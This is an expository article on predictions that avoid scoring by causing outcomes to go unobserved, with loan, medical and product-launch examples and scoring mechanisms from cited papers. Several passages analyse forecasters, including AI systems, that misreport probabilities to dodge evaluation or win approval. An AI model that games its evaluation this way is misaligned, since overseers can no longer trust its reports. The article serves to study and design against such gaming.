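# Predictions that avoid scoring by preventing the outcome from being observed

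## How a prediction can decide whether its outcome is recorded

People usually judge a forecaster by comparing forecasts with what happened. After a weather service announces a 30 percent chance of rain, someone checks a rain gauge, and over many days the record shows how good the service is. This method requires an outcome for every forecast, or at least for a fair sample of them.

Some forecasts lead to actions that prevent the outcome from being observed. If a bank refuses a loan because the applicant is forecast to be unlikely to repay, the applicant can neither repay nor default, and the bank's records are the same whether the forecast was right or wrong. A forecaster, human or machine, might exploit this to get a good score. Even if nobody means to hide anything, anyone who evaluates or retrains a prediction model on only the recorded outcomes may draw false conclusions.

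### One loan application in five steps

Suppose a lender asks a forecaster how likely an applicant is to repay. The forecaster may be a loan officer, a statistical model or an AI system. The lender also has a decision rule, which is a rule for turning forecasts into actions: approve if the forecast is 0.6 or more, otherwise refuse. The figure 0.6 is the approval threshold. Each application then takes this course:

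1. Report: the forecaster reads the file and states a probability.
2. Decision rule: the lender holds that probability against 0.6.
3. Action: the lender pays out the loan or turns the applicant away.
4. Outcome: the borrower repays or defaults, if there is a borrower.
5. Score: the lender compares the forecast with the outcome and grades it.

If the predicted probability of repayment is 0.7, the lender makes the loan, records whether it is repaid, and scores the prediction. If the predicted probability is 0.5, the lender refuses the loan, so there is no outcome to record and the prediction can't be scored.

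*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes almost the same chain for machine learning. A decision-maker publishes a model, the population responds to it, the model assigns each person a score f(x), and the decision-maker accepts everyone whose score reaches a threshold τ. The decision-maker sees the label y that the model was built to predict only for the people accepted, which is why researchers call such labels selective. The score f(x) is therefore the prediction to be tested, and it also determines whether the decision-maker sees the outcome that would test it.

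A rigid threshold is the most severe form of the problem and the easiest to follow, but real decision rules are often looser. Organisations commonly use a threshold to divide risk scores into "high" and "low", but *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) points out that a prediction can inform the person who decides without determining what that person does. In its sepsis example, the high-risk label pages a nurse. A loan officer who can overrule the threshold will sometimes approve an applicant at 0.5, and the outcome of that loan can then be used to score the forecast.

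### What honesty costs under a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the observed outcome into a reward or a penalty. Many such formulas work badly. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, describes a natural first attempt, in which the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If a loan applicant's true chance of repaying is 0.7, an honest report scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a report of 1 scores 0.7 on average, so a forecaster who wants points will claim certainty.

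Under a proper scoring rule, reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write S(P, Q) for the expected penalty of a forecaster who believes Q and reports P. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. (Authors who count points instead of penalties turn the inequality round.)

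The best-known strictly proper rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing verification schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system", and he wanted a scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". For a yes-or-no event the Brier loss is (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. When the true chance is q, the expected loss is

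q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the forecaster's report. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when the report is honest (p = q). For the applicant with q = 0.7, the sums are as follows.

| Report | Loss if the applicant repays | Loss if the applicant defaults | Expected loss | Lender's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
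| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | refuse |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | approve |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | approve |

If the forecaster believes the chance of repayment is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting either 0.5 or 0.9. (Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice as large. A constant forecast of 0.3 scores 0.42 if it rains three times in ten.) But the lender approves the loan at 0.9 and refuses it at 0.5, so only the report of 0.9 is scored. For the report of 0.5, 0.25 is the average penalty the forecaster would have received if the loan had been made. Whether the refusal leaves the forecaster better off depends on what score the lender credits for a case with no outcome.

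The argument for honesty therefore requires that somebody observes the outcome and that the report does not affect it. The definition of a score already includes the first condition. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) base the score on the forecast and on "the event or value that materializes", so there is no score if nothing materializes. The second condition usually goes unstated, but in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) found it in a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event. Brier's rain meets both conditions, since it falls regardless of the forecast and the gauge is always there to measure it. Some AI safety researchers would restore both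 conditions artificially by scoring an answer only after a random "erasure event" hides it from everyone who might act on it.

### Altered outcomes and missing outcomes

A forecast that changes the outcome without hiding it creates a different problem, with its own large literature. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In their example, a bank estimates that a customer has an elevated risk of default, so it charges a high interest rate, which raises the risk further.

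The idea that a prediction can change what it predicts is much older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. A prediction can make itself true or false. A platform that expects a visitor to like a video displays it prominently and so gets the click, while a navigation service that reports an empty road fills it with cars. Sometimes the change is intended. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) mentions predictions of illness that doctors use to prevent it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) uses the example of heart disease, where a forecast affects treatment and habits, and through them the chance of disease, but does not change the patient's age or smoking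 history.

Proper scoring rules can fail to reward honesty when a prediction changes the probability of its outcome. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) assumes that a report p̂ shifts the true probability from p to αp̂ + (1 − α)p. If α is 0.2, p is 0.7 and misreporting carries no penalty, the best report under the Brier loss is about 0.77. This report raises the true probability to about 0.71 and lowers the expected loss from 0.21 to roughly 0.207, because an event is easier to predict when its probability is further from 0.5. The gain is tiny, but Chan proves that in this model no strictly proper rule makes the honest report optimal unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1, however heavily an auditor penalizes misreporting.

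Honesty is harder to define when the forecast affects the event. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) count a report as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes once the report is out. In their example, a newspaper publishes an AI's prediction of a bank run, and readers withdraw money accordingly. With the response curve they choose, there are fixed points at run probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Their expected Brier losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so a forecaster who cares about the score has a reason to avoid 0.6, but no reason to prefer 0.1, where a run is unlikely, to 0.9, where it is likely. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point.

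Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of getting a low loss. Learning means predicting present conditions well, and steering means changing the world so that it is easier to predict. Steering in this sense still produces a recorded outcome. The bank sees whether the customer with the high interest rate defaulted, and the newspaper sees whether depositors queued. People can therefore compute the figures, even if they disagree about what they mean.

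A refusal leaves nothing to compute. The cases that matter here are of this kind, where nobody ever records the outcome that would test the forecast:

- A lender refuses an applicant on a forecast of 0.5. Nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.
- A doctor reads that a patient has little chance of benefiting from an operation and does not operate. The hospital can follow what happens to the patient without surgery, but the forecast was about what would happen with it.
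- A company asks how likely a new product is to reach its sales target if launched, hears "one in ten", and drops the project. There are no sales to count.

*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* writes a separate outcome for each action, using Y(d) for the outcome under decision d. This notation helps in the patient's case because the forecast was about Y(operation), but the doctor observes Y(no operation). A hospital that scored the forecast against the observed outcome would be using the outcome of a different decision from the one the forecast was about.

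A conditional forecast states what will happen if someone takes a given action. Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts as a remedy for performativity. If a forecast influences the outcome only through the action, then the probability of the outcome given each action does not depend on the forecast. In their example, a plain forecast of many infections in an epidemic leads to social distancing, which makes the forecast wrong, whereas a forecast of "many infections without distancing, few with it" can be correct.

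Making a forecast conditional on the action solves the problem of forecasts that change the outcome, but not of forecasts that prevent it from being observed. Under their definitions, a conditional forecast is observationally correct if it is right about every action that has some chance of occurring, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the actions that have none. Which actions have a chance of occurring depends on the forecast itself. If a forecaster says "0.5 if you lend" to a lender who never lends below 0.6, the lender will refuse the loan and no one will observe whether the applicant would have repaid it. The forecast can therefore be wrong about the applicant and still be observationally correct.

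A single system can have both problems. A bank alters some outcomes by charging risky customers more, and never observes others because it turns the riskiest customers away. Either problem can also occur without the other. Valdrighi and colleagues construct an example in which the population does not respond to the model, and retraining on only the accepted cases still goes as far wrong as the set of possible models allows.

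### How an outcome goes missing

When a lender refuses a loan, there can be no repayment to record. Similarly, a defendant whom a judge detains before trial cannot miss the court date. Further data collection cannot recover these outcomes because they never happened. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) starts from the fact that courts observe non-appearance only among defendants whom judges released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that past detentions censor the very outcomes that pretrial risk tools are meant to predict.

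In other cases, the event either happens or doesn't, but nobody measures it. If a patient's predicted risk is low enough that the doctor skips the diagnostic test, the patient still either has the disease or doesn't. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) describes a case from automated trading on decentralised cryptocurrency exchanges where the outcome is even easier to recover. A token that the trading system declined to buy continues to trade, so anyone can follow the market to see how the rejected choice would have turned out. For rejected borrowers, bail applicants and job candidates, by contrast, the outcome does not exist unless somebody sets up a separate way of observing it. Recovering an unmeasured outcome takes a test or a database query, while observing one that the decision made impossible requires changing the decision, for example by lending to someone the lender would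 have refused.

A forecast can also go unscored because the platform annuls the question. Metaculus annulled *How many people will step down of OpenAI’s Executives or Board*, which asked about departures before a meeting on 10 October and had 21 forecasters. There is no sign that any forecast caused this annulment, and an annulment is relevant here only when the forecast makes it more likely. A conditional question such as "if the company launches, will it reach its target?" is the obvious candidate, since a pessimistic forecast can stop the launch and void the question.

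### Seeking an unscored case and merely producing one

Two different kinds of predictor can leave a lender with no record of whether an applicant would have repaid. Suppose one estimates a 0.7 chance of repayment but reports 0.5 to fall below the lender's threshold, because a refusal spares it an expected loss of 0.21. Another, a credit model with little data on people like this applicant, reports its actual estimate of 0.5 and is mistaken. The lender refuses the loan in both cases. The credit model wasn't aiming for a refusal, and its error persists only because there is no repayment to contradict it.

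Showing that errors go unchecked as a side effect requires comparing forecasts for people below the threshold with their actual outcomes, which can come from any source. It does not require evidence about the model's objective. If 70% of applicants rated 0.5 repay, the model was wrong about them, and the lender's ordinary records could not have revealed the error.

The same finding would not show that a predictor seeks refusals. Many forecasts just under 0.6 would not show it either, since an overly pessimistic model could also produce them. Evidence of motive has to show that the forecast depends on whether it can prevent scoring. One could test this by giving the forecaster the same file twice, once under the usual threshold and once with a credible promise that the lender will approve everyone. The applicant's chance of repaying a loan is the same both times, so an honest forecaster has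 no reason to change the answer. If the forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.7 under the promise, the change shows that the forecaster reported 0.5 to get the loan refused and avoid being scored.

A system can have an incentive to prevent an outcome from being recorded without acting on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) makes this distinction for learning systems that can improve their performance by changing the data they will encounter. It calls an incentive "hidden" when it is present but the learner behaves as if it were not. The paper provides small test environments where a learner can improve its score either as intended or by shifting the data, and the learner fails to the extent that it shifts the data. These tests involve altered data rather than missing outcomes, so the results do not carry over directly, but the same design can be used to test for missing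 outcomes. The paper also warns that changing the learning algorithm or training regime can cause a learner to start acting on a hidden incentive, so a good result for one version of a system is weak evidence about the next.

Selection by the lender is harder to classify. A lender who tries several models and keeps the one with the best average score on recorded outcomes may end up with one that gives low forecasts to all the difficult applicants, whose outcomes then go unrecorded. The model need not have any goal of avoiding scoring, and its forecasts would stay the same in an experiment with repeated files. The lender's selection method would create the bias towards unscored cases, so evidence of it would have to come from the discarded models.

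## When a forecaster gains from a refusal that hides the outcome

A lender who scores forecasts has to decide what to enter for an applicant it refused. A forecaster who cares only about its score gains from a refusal if that entry is better than the score it would expect from an honest report on an approved loan. Suppose again that the lender approves at a forecast of 0.6 or more, and that this forecaster knows it. The table shows which report has the best expected score under four ways of counting a refused applicant.

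| What the lender does with a refused case | Best report at a belief of 0.5 | Best report at a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up penalties and counts it as 0 | anything below 0.6 | anything below 0.6 |
| Adds up rewards and counts it as 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Averages over the scored cases only | anything below 0.6 | anything below 0.6, if the other scored cases are easier to predict |
| Records it as a default | 0 | 0 |

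### Counting a refusal as zero

If the lender adds up Brier losses and enters 0 for a refusal, the forecaster does best when the lender refuses everyone. At a belief of 0.7, reporting 0.5 avoids an expected loss of 0.21. The avoided loss is largest for applicants at the threshold, where it is 0.24. It falls to 0.0475 at a belief of 0.95 and disappears only when the forecaster is certain of repayment. Reporting 0.59 for an applicant it rates at 0.7 avoids as much loss as reporting 0, and looks like ordinary caution.

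Now suppose the lender pays rewards instead. A common choice is the quadratic reward, which equals 1 minus twice the Brier loss. If the forecaster believes q, reports p and the lender makes the loan, the expected reward is

1 − 2[q(1 − q) + (p − q)²].

When the lender observes every outcome, the forecaster has the same incentives whether the lender gives it this reward or penalizes it by the Brier loss, since one is a shifted and rescaled version of the other. When refusals count as 0, the choice between them reverses the incentive. Under the reward, a forecaster with a belief of 0.5 earns 0 if it reports 0.5, because the lender refuses the loan. If it reports 0.6, the lender approves the loan and the forecaster expects to earn 0.48. Even a forecaster who is certain that the applicant will default expects 0.28 from a report of 0.6, so a forecaster rewarded this way will recommend every applicant.

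York, Dahleh and Parkes (2021), in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, use this case as their starting point. They want to pay people in poor communities to say which of their neighbours would repay a loan. They call the payment a truncated quadratic rule, because it is defined only for reports above the lender's threshold, and they show that with a threshold of 0.6 anyone whose belief is lower earns more by reporting slightly over 0.6. (Their lender approves only reports strictly above the threshold, so a report of exactly 0.6 would not be enough.)

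### Averaging over the scored cases

Averaging a forecaster's score over only the scored cases gives the forecaster a reason to choose which cases get scored. Many people prefer an average to a total when comparing forecasters, because a total depends on how many cases each one handled.

Suppose there are ten applicants, and the forecaster believes that five have a 0.95 chance of repaying and five have a 0.7 chance. If it reports honestly, the lender approves all ten, and the expected mean Brier loss is (5 × 0.0475 + 5 × 0.21) / 10, or about 0.129. If it instead reports 0.5 for the five applicants at 0.7, the lender refuses them, and the expected mean loss falls to 0.0475 only because the applicants who were harder to predict are no longer scored.

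This costs the lender money. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 1.5, so a loan with repayment probability q earns 2.5q − 1.5 on average. The lender's threshold is q = 0.6 because the average is zero there. Each applicant at 0.7 is worth 0.25, so the five refusals reduce the lender's expected profit by 1.25, from 5.625 for all ten loans to 4.375. If the lender chose between this forecaster and an honest one by their average scores, it would pick the one that reduces its expected profit by 22 percent.

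Leaving a case out of an average has the same effect as scoring it at the average of the remaining cases. The effective score for a refusal therefore improves as the forecaster hides more of its difficult cases. If one of the ten applicants had a 0.99 chance of repaying, the forecaster would get its best expected average by having the lender approve only that person. A lender can guard against the most obvious form of this by publishing the number of scored cases next to the average, although a low number could also mean that the forecaster happened to get weak applicants.

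Averaging doesn't give the forecaster a reason to inflate reports. An honest report on an applicant at or above 0.6 has an expected loss of at most 0.24, while raising the report on an applicant below the threshold to 0.6 gives an expected loss above 0.24. Adding such a case would therefore raise the average loss.

### Recording a refusal as a default

A lender's database may record repayment as 1 and everything else as 0, including applicants who never got a loan. A forecast of 0 is then self-confirming, because the lender refuses the applicant, the database records a 0, and the Brier loss is 0. A hospital makes the same mistake if it records a test that nobody ordered as negative.

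In this case the forecaster has a reason to report exactly 0 rather than just any number below the threshold. At a belief of 0.5, an honest report leads to a refusal, a recorded default and a loss of 0.25, while a report of 0 leads to the same refusal and no loss. So even a forecaster with no wish to change the lender's decision gains by exaggerating its pessimism. For the ten applicants above, ten reports of 0 would produce a perfect record and no loans, and the lender would forgo the whole 5.625. The remedy is for the lender to store refusals as missing, though it still has to decide how to count them.

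### A fixed payment for each refusal

If each refusal counts as zero, the forecaster gains by causing refusals when the other scores are penalties, and by preventing them when the other scores are rewards. The lender could instead pay the forecaster a fixed amount k for each refusal, chosen so that the forecaster gains nothing by moving a report across the threshold.

The approval threshold is t, and G(q) is the expected reward for an honest report at belief q when the lender makes the loan. For the quadratic reward, G(q) = q² + (1 − q)². The right value of k follows in four steps.

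1. A forecaster whose belief is t or higher can earn G(q) by honesty or k by provoking a refusal. It has no reason to provoke one if G(q) ≥ k. At q = t this requires G(t) ≥ k.
2. A forecaster whose belief is below t earns k by honesty. To get the loan approved it must report at least t, and the report that costs it least is t itself. The expected reward of any fixed report is a straight line in q, since it is q times the payment for repayment plus (1 − q) times the payment for default. The line for a report of t touches the curve G at q = t and never rises above it, because under a proper scoring rule no report beats honesty when the lender scores everything. So this lie earns G(t) + G′(t)(q − t), where G′(t) is the slope of the curve at t.
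3. For beliefs only just below t, the lie earns almost exactly G(t), so k must be at least G(t). Combined with step 1, this leaves k = G(t) as the only candidate.
4. With k = G(t), the lie gains G′(t)(q − t) over honesty. Since q − t is negative, this is a loss or a tie if the slope is zero or positive, and a gain if the slope is negative. So G must not be falling at t. That also takes care of the beliefs above t, because G curves upwards under any proper rule: if it isn't falling at t, it doesn't fall later, and every belief above t earns at least k.

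The quadratic reward passes this test at t = 0.6, where G(0.6) = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 and G is rising. If the lender gives a score of 0.52 for each refusal, a forecaster whose probability is 0.7 expects 0.58 from honesty and 0.52 from hiding, while one whose probability is 0.5 gets 0.52 from honesty and expects 0.48 from inflating. This score is equivalent to a Brier loss of 0.24 per refusal. Averaged over all ten applicants, the loss is then 0.129 for the honest forecaster and 0.144 for the one who hides five of them, so the honest forecaster now ranks ahead.

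The reward for a refused case, k, has to be exact, because an error moves the threshold at which the lender really lends. If the lender treated a refused case as if the forecaster had said "fifty-fifty", k would be 0.50. That is only 0.02 too low, but any forecaster with a belief between 0.55 and 0.6 would now gain by reporting 0.6. If k were 0.58, any forecaster with a belief between 0.6 and 0.7 would gain from a refusal.

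At t = 0.3, no fixed payment works with the quadratic reward. A threshold this low suits a lender or investor whose successes earn much more than its failures cost. The only candidate is k = 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58, but G is falling at 0.3, because the quadratic reward is symmetric around 0.5 and favors confidence in either direction. York and colleagues show that, with this payment, a person whose belief lies between t and 1 − t does better by provoking a refusal. The payment also fails for beliefs below t, as the following sums show.

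| Belief | Payment for a refusal | Best expected reward if the lender approves | What the lender wants | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.74, by reporting 0.3 | refusal | approval |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.50, by reporting 0.5 | approval | refusal |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.68, by reporting 0.8 | approval | approval |

A forecaster who believes the chance of repayment is 0.1 is nearly sure of a default and can collect a good reward for expecting one, but only if the lender makes the loan. So the lender ends up funding the best and worst applicants and refusing those in between.

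Even where the fixed payment works, all reports below t earn the same amount. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.2 can report 0.2, 0 or 0.59 and still receive 0.52. York and colleagues accept this because the lender still makes the right decision. Forecasters whose beliefs are above the threshold do best only by reporting them honestly, and below the threshold the lender refuses anyway. But the lender can't tell from the reports which refused applicants came close. If it later lowers its threshold to 0.5, it can't use the old reports to find the people it should now approve.

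### Moving the minimum to the lender's threshold

York and colleagues avoid the failure at low thresholds by replacing the symmetric reward with a rule devised by the statistician Robert Winkler. Under this rule, the forecaster's reward is an ordinary proper score minus the score that a report exactly at the threshold would have received on the same outcome.

The Brier loss shows most simply why this works. If the forecaster believes q and reports p, the expected improvement over a report of t is

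(q − t)² − (p − q)².

An honest report has an expected score of (q − t)², which is never negative, and a refusal scores 0. If q is below t, any report high enough to get the loan approved is at least as far from q as t is, so the forecaster can't expect to gain from it. In the derivation above, G(t) and k are both 0, and the curve is lowest at t, where the lender's decision changes. At t = 0.3, a forecaster who believes 0.5 now expects 0.04 from an honest report and gets 0 from a refusal. One who believes 0.1 and reports 0.5 expects a score of −0.12.

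York and colleagues build their version from the logarithmic score, which rewards the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. If c is the lender's threshold, the recommender's payment is ln(p/c) / (−ln c) when the borrower repays and ln((1 − p)/(1 − c)) / (−ln c) when the borrower defaults. With c = 0.3, someone who reports 0.5 receives 0.42 on repayment and owes 0.28 on default. If they also believe the chance of repayment is 0.5, they expect to gain about 0.07 on average. York and colleagues prove that for one recommender and one borrower, an honest report is always optimal, and that it is the only optimal report when the belief is above the threshold.

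The Winkler rule also no longer pays forecasters for doing no work. A forecaster who reported 0 for every applicant without opening a file would collect 0.52 each time under the fixed payment, but nothing under the Winkler rule. However, the Winkler rule sometimes requires an honest recommender to pay the lender after a default, which might be hard to enforce in the villages York and colleagues have in mind.

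### Several recommenders and the chance of being scored

A lender in a village can ask several neighbours about the same borrower and combine their reports. Each neighbour then has a personal threshold, which their report must exceed for the loan to be approved, given what the others say. Suppose three neighbours report 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, and the lender approves the loan if the average is above 0.5. The neighbour who said 0.4 has a personal threshold of 0.2, because a report of 0.2 would lower the average to exactly 0.5. York and colleagues apply the Winkler rule to each neighbour, using the personal threshold in place of the lender's threshold.

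Asking several people also solves much of the problem of reports below the threshold, where the forecaster could say anything without being scored. The neighbours report at the same time, so none of them knows their own threshold. York and colleagues assume a "grain of no veto", meaning some chance that the others are so positive that the lender will approve the loan even if this neighbour reports 0. A neighbour's threshold may therefore be below whatever they believe, in which case the lender makes the loan and scores the report. Someone who believes 0.2 can no longer report 0.59 without lowering their expected score, and reporting honestly is the only best choice at every belief.

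If the lender uses a weighted average and any combination of beliefs is possible, the condition holds whenever the largest weight is less than 1 − c. For a threshold of 0.6, three neighbours with equal weights are enough. A threshold of 0.9 requires at least eleven.

This is a clever use of uncertainty, but the condition guarantees only that a false report lowers the forecaster's expected payoff, and the loss may be small. With three equal neighbours and a threshold of 0.6, an honest report of 0.1 gets scored only if the other two average more than 0.85. Someone who thinks this very unlikely has little to lose by reporting 0.3 instead. The neighbours also have to be uncertain about one another. That uncertainty is missing in decision markets, where each trader sees the current estimate before changing it, and earlier work found that the decision-maker has to randomise to keep traders honest.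 Neighbours who discuss a borrower before they report would be in much the same position. York and colleagues leave collusion for future work, although they mention that lenders have asked for it.

York and colleagues also describe an earlier field scheme by Hussam, Rigol and Roth that pays recommenders for agreeing with their peers. The payment doesn't depend on repayment, so it can still be calculated if the lender refuses the loan. The scheme also partly cancelled people's incentive to lie for relatives. But it can't reward a neighbour for being right about a borrower everyone else has misjudged, except by luck. A payment based on repayment can do that, provided the lender makes the loan.

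### When the lender can't fund everyone

The truncated Winkler rule relies on the lender having enough money for every borrower who clears the threshold. If funds are short, refusing one borrower can mean lending to another, and a recommender may care which of the two forecasts gets scored.

York and colleagues give an example with three recommenders, two borrowers, money for one loan and a threshold of 0.5. The lender averages the reports.

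| | Recommender 1 | Recommender 2 | Recommender 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about borrower A | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Belief about borrower B | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

If everyone reports honestly, A gets the loan and recommender 2 expects a payment of 0.07. But recommender 2 is much more optimistic about B than the others are, and would earn more if B got the loan and repaid it. By reporting 0 for A, recommender 2 lowers A's average to 0.43, so the loan goes to B and recommender 2's expected payment rises to 0.17. The report of 0 is as far below recommender 2's true belief as a report can be, but nobody can test it because A never gets a loan. The expected payments of the other two recommenders, who reported honestly, fall to 0.04 each.

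The alternative that York and colleagues propose adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, which economists use in auctions and which charges each participant for the difference that participant makes to everyone else. It works as follows:

1. The lender gives each recommender a weight and estimates each borrower's chance of repaying as the weighted average of the reports.
2. It lends to the borrowers with the highest estimates, as long as they beat the threshold.
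3. For each funded borrower who repays, it pays each recommender an amount equal to that recommender's weight, whatever the recommender reported. For a default it pays nothing.
4. It charges each recommender the amount by which the others, judging by their own reports, would have been better off if this recommender had said nothing.

York and colleagues include the threshold by adding imaginary borrowers, each worth c to the lender. If an imaginary borrower wins, the lender keeps its money.

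In the example above, each weight is 1/3 and the imaginary borrower is worth 0.5. Without recommender 2, the others' reports add up to 0.433 for A and 0.267 for B, so the lender would lend to neither. If recommender 2 is honest, A gets the loan. Recommender 2 expects 0.4/3 = 0.133 from A's repayment and pays a charge of 0.5 − 0.433 = 0.067, which leaves 0.067. If recommender 2 reports 0 for A, B gets the loan. The expected payment rises to 0.283, but the charge rises to 0.233, which leaves 0.050, so recommender 2 no longer gains by lying. In both cases, recommender 2 expects to keep the true average belief about the funded borrower minus 0.5, so it does best when the lender picks the better borrower.

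The payment can reward honesty even though it ignores the report, because the report matters only through the lender's choice, and the charge makes each recommender bear the consequences of changing that choice. York and colleagues prove that honesty is the only best policy if there are at least three recommenders, any combination of beliefs is possible, and every weight is below the smaller of c and 1 − c. They also show how to scale the payments and add a sum that doesn't depend on the recommender's own report, so that nobody ends up owing money. The lender has to combine reports by a weighted average, whereas the Winkler rule allows any method in which a higher report never lowers the estimate.

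None of these rules recovers a missing outcome. If the recommenders are honestly mistaken about a borrower whom the lender refuses, the mistake remains.

### The Uganda loans

York and colleagues mentioned in 2021 that a first deployment of their scheme was under way in Uganda, with 100 agricultural borrowers and a local university as a partner. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) presents results. In four villages, the researchers gathered loan applicants among the farmers, asked other villagers how likely each farmer was to repay, and lent about $80 each to 79 farmers, 85 percent of whom repaid in full. The villagers gave 340 reports on these borrowers, just over four per borrower, and the mean of the borrowers' average ratings was 0.833.

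So the villagers' forecasts were close to the truth on average for the people who got loans. This is encouraging, but a group can get the average right without being able to tell good borrowers from bad ones, and the result is no evidence about farmers who didn't get loans.

The design of the study is more interesting than these totals. The researchers used four settings, which combined two lending policies with two ways of paying recommenders:

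- lend to the highest-rated farmers and pay recommenders for accuracy
- lend to the highest-rated farmers and pay recommenders a constant amount
- lend to all the farmers and pay recommenders for accuracy
- lend to all the farmers and pay recommenders a constant amount

When the researchers lend to everyone, a recommender can't prevent a report from being scored. If recommenders paid for accuracy gave different ratings when only the highest-rated farmers got loans, that would suggest they were trying to influence which loans got made. The settings with constant pay would show how much of the difference came from other motives, such as wanting a friend to get a loan. But Wüthrich and colleagues pool the data from all four settings to calibrate a simulation of a payment mechanism that the villagers never used, and the settings can't be compared using pooled figures. Even a comparison of the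 settings would be weak with 79 loans. If the researchers divided them evenly, each setting had about twenty, and the standard error of a repayment rate near 85 percent would be about 8 percentage points.

### Other reasons to want an approval

A forecaster has a separate stake in approval if it gains from the decision itself, however it is scored. A wish to avoid scoring arises only because the decision determines whether there will be a score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives an example of a separate stake, in which a weather forecaster overstates the chance of rain so that the mayor will move a ceremony to a banquet hall owned by the forecaster's relative. The outcome is still observed in this case, because the whole town can see whether it rains.

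Bank pay can also create a separate stake. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2011) compared three pay schemes in experiments with commercial loan officers. One rewarded them for making loans, another for loans that performed, and a third added a penalty for default. The first gives officers a stake in approval. The second, which has no penalty, resembles the truncated quadratic rule, since an officer gets nothing for refusing an applicant and has nothing to lose by approving one. A later version of the paper (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2013) reports that officers rated the same loans as significantly less risky under permissive incentives than under pay for performance, even though many had years of experience. This is good evidence that pay can distort a stated risk, but it concerns officers who lean towards approval and doesn't show anyone seeking refusals to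 protect a score.

The two motives also call for different remedies. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) analyse an agent, such as an AI model asking for permission to act, that receives an accuracy score whether or not it is approved, and a separate prize if it is. In their running example, the principal breaks even at a success probability of 0.4, and the prize is worth 0.09 in units of Brier loss. An agent that believes 0.4 will then inflate its report to 0.7 at most, since (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09. The principal can approve exactly the agents it wants by accepting only reports of 0.7 or more, even though the reports remain inflated. A penalty for approval equal to the prize would make the reports honest as well. Moving the threshold does not help a lender who adds up penalties and counts refusals as 0, because a forecaster who isn't certain of repayment can lower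 its expected penalty by staying below any threshold the lender sets.

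## Abandoned projects and forecasts for options never tried

A company that can afford to launch only one of three new products may ask a forecaster for the chance that each would reach its sales target if launched. The company launches the product with the highest forecast and drops the other two, so one conditional forecast is scored and two become void. York and colleagues ran into this problem when a village lender had money for only one of two borrowers. The problem is harder to solve here than when the only decision is whether to approve or refuse one option, because a forecaster who talks the company out of one product also talks it into another, and is then scored on that other product.

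### Why the usual scoring rules fail when the highest forecast wins

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm were the first to treat the problem formally, in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In their model, a decision-maker has a finite list of actions, each of which ends well or badly. A single expert states the probability of a good outcome for every action. The decision-maker then takes the action with the highest stated probability (the "max rule") and scores the expert's forecast for that action against the outcome. The expert cares which action is taken only because it affects the score.

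*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells an earlier example in which a company chooses between two projects based on an expert's forecasts and rates the expert with the logarithmic score. Project A has a 0.5 chance of success and project B has a 0.25 chance. If the expert is honest, the company picks A and the expert's expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the expert reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the company picks B and the expected score is 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75, or −0.56. The expert does better with B because a project that will probably fail is easier to forecast than a coin toss. The false report about A doesn't lower the expert's score because the company never starts A.

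Othman and Sandholm proved that a scoring rule cannot stop predictions from avoiding scoring by preventing the outcome from being observed if it treats success and failure alike, as the Brier loss and the logarithmic score do.

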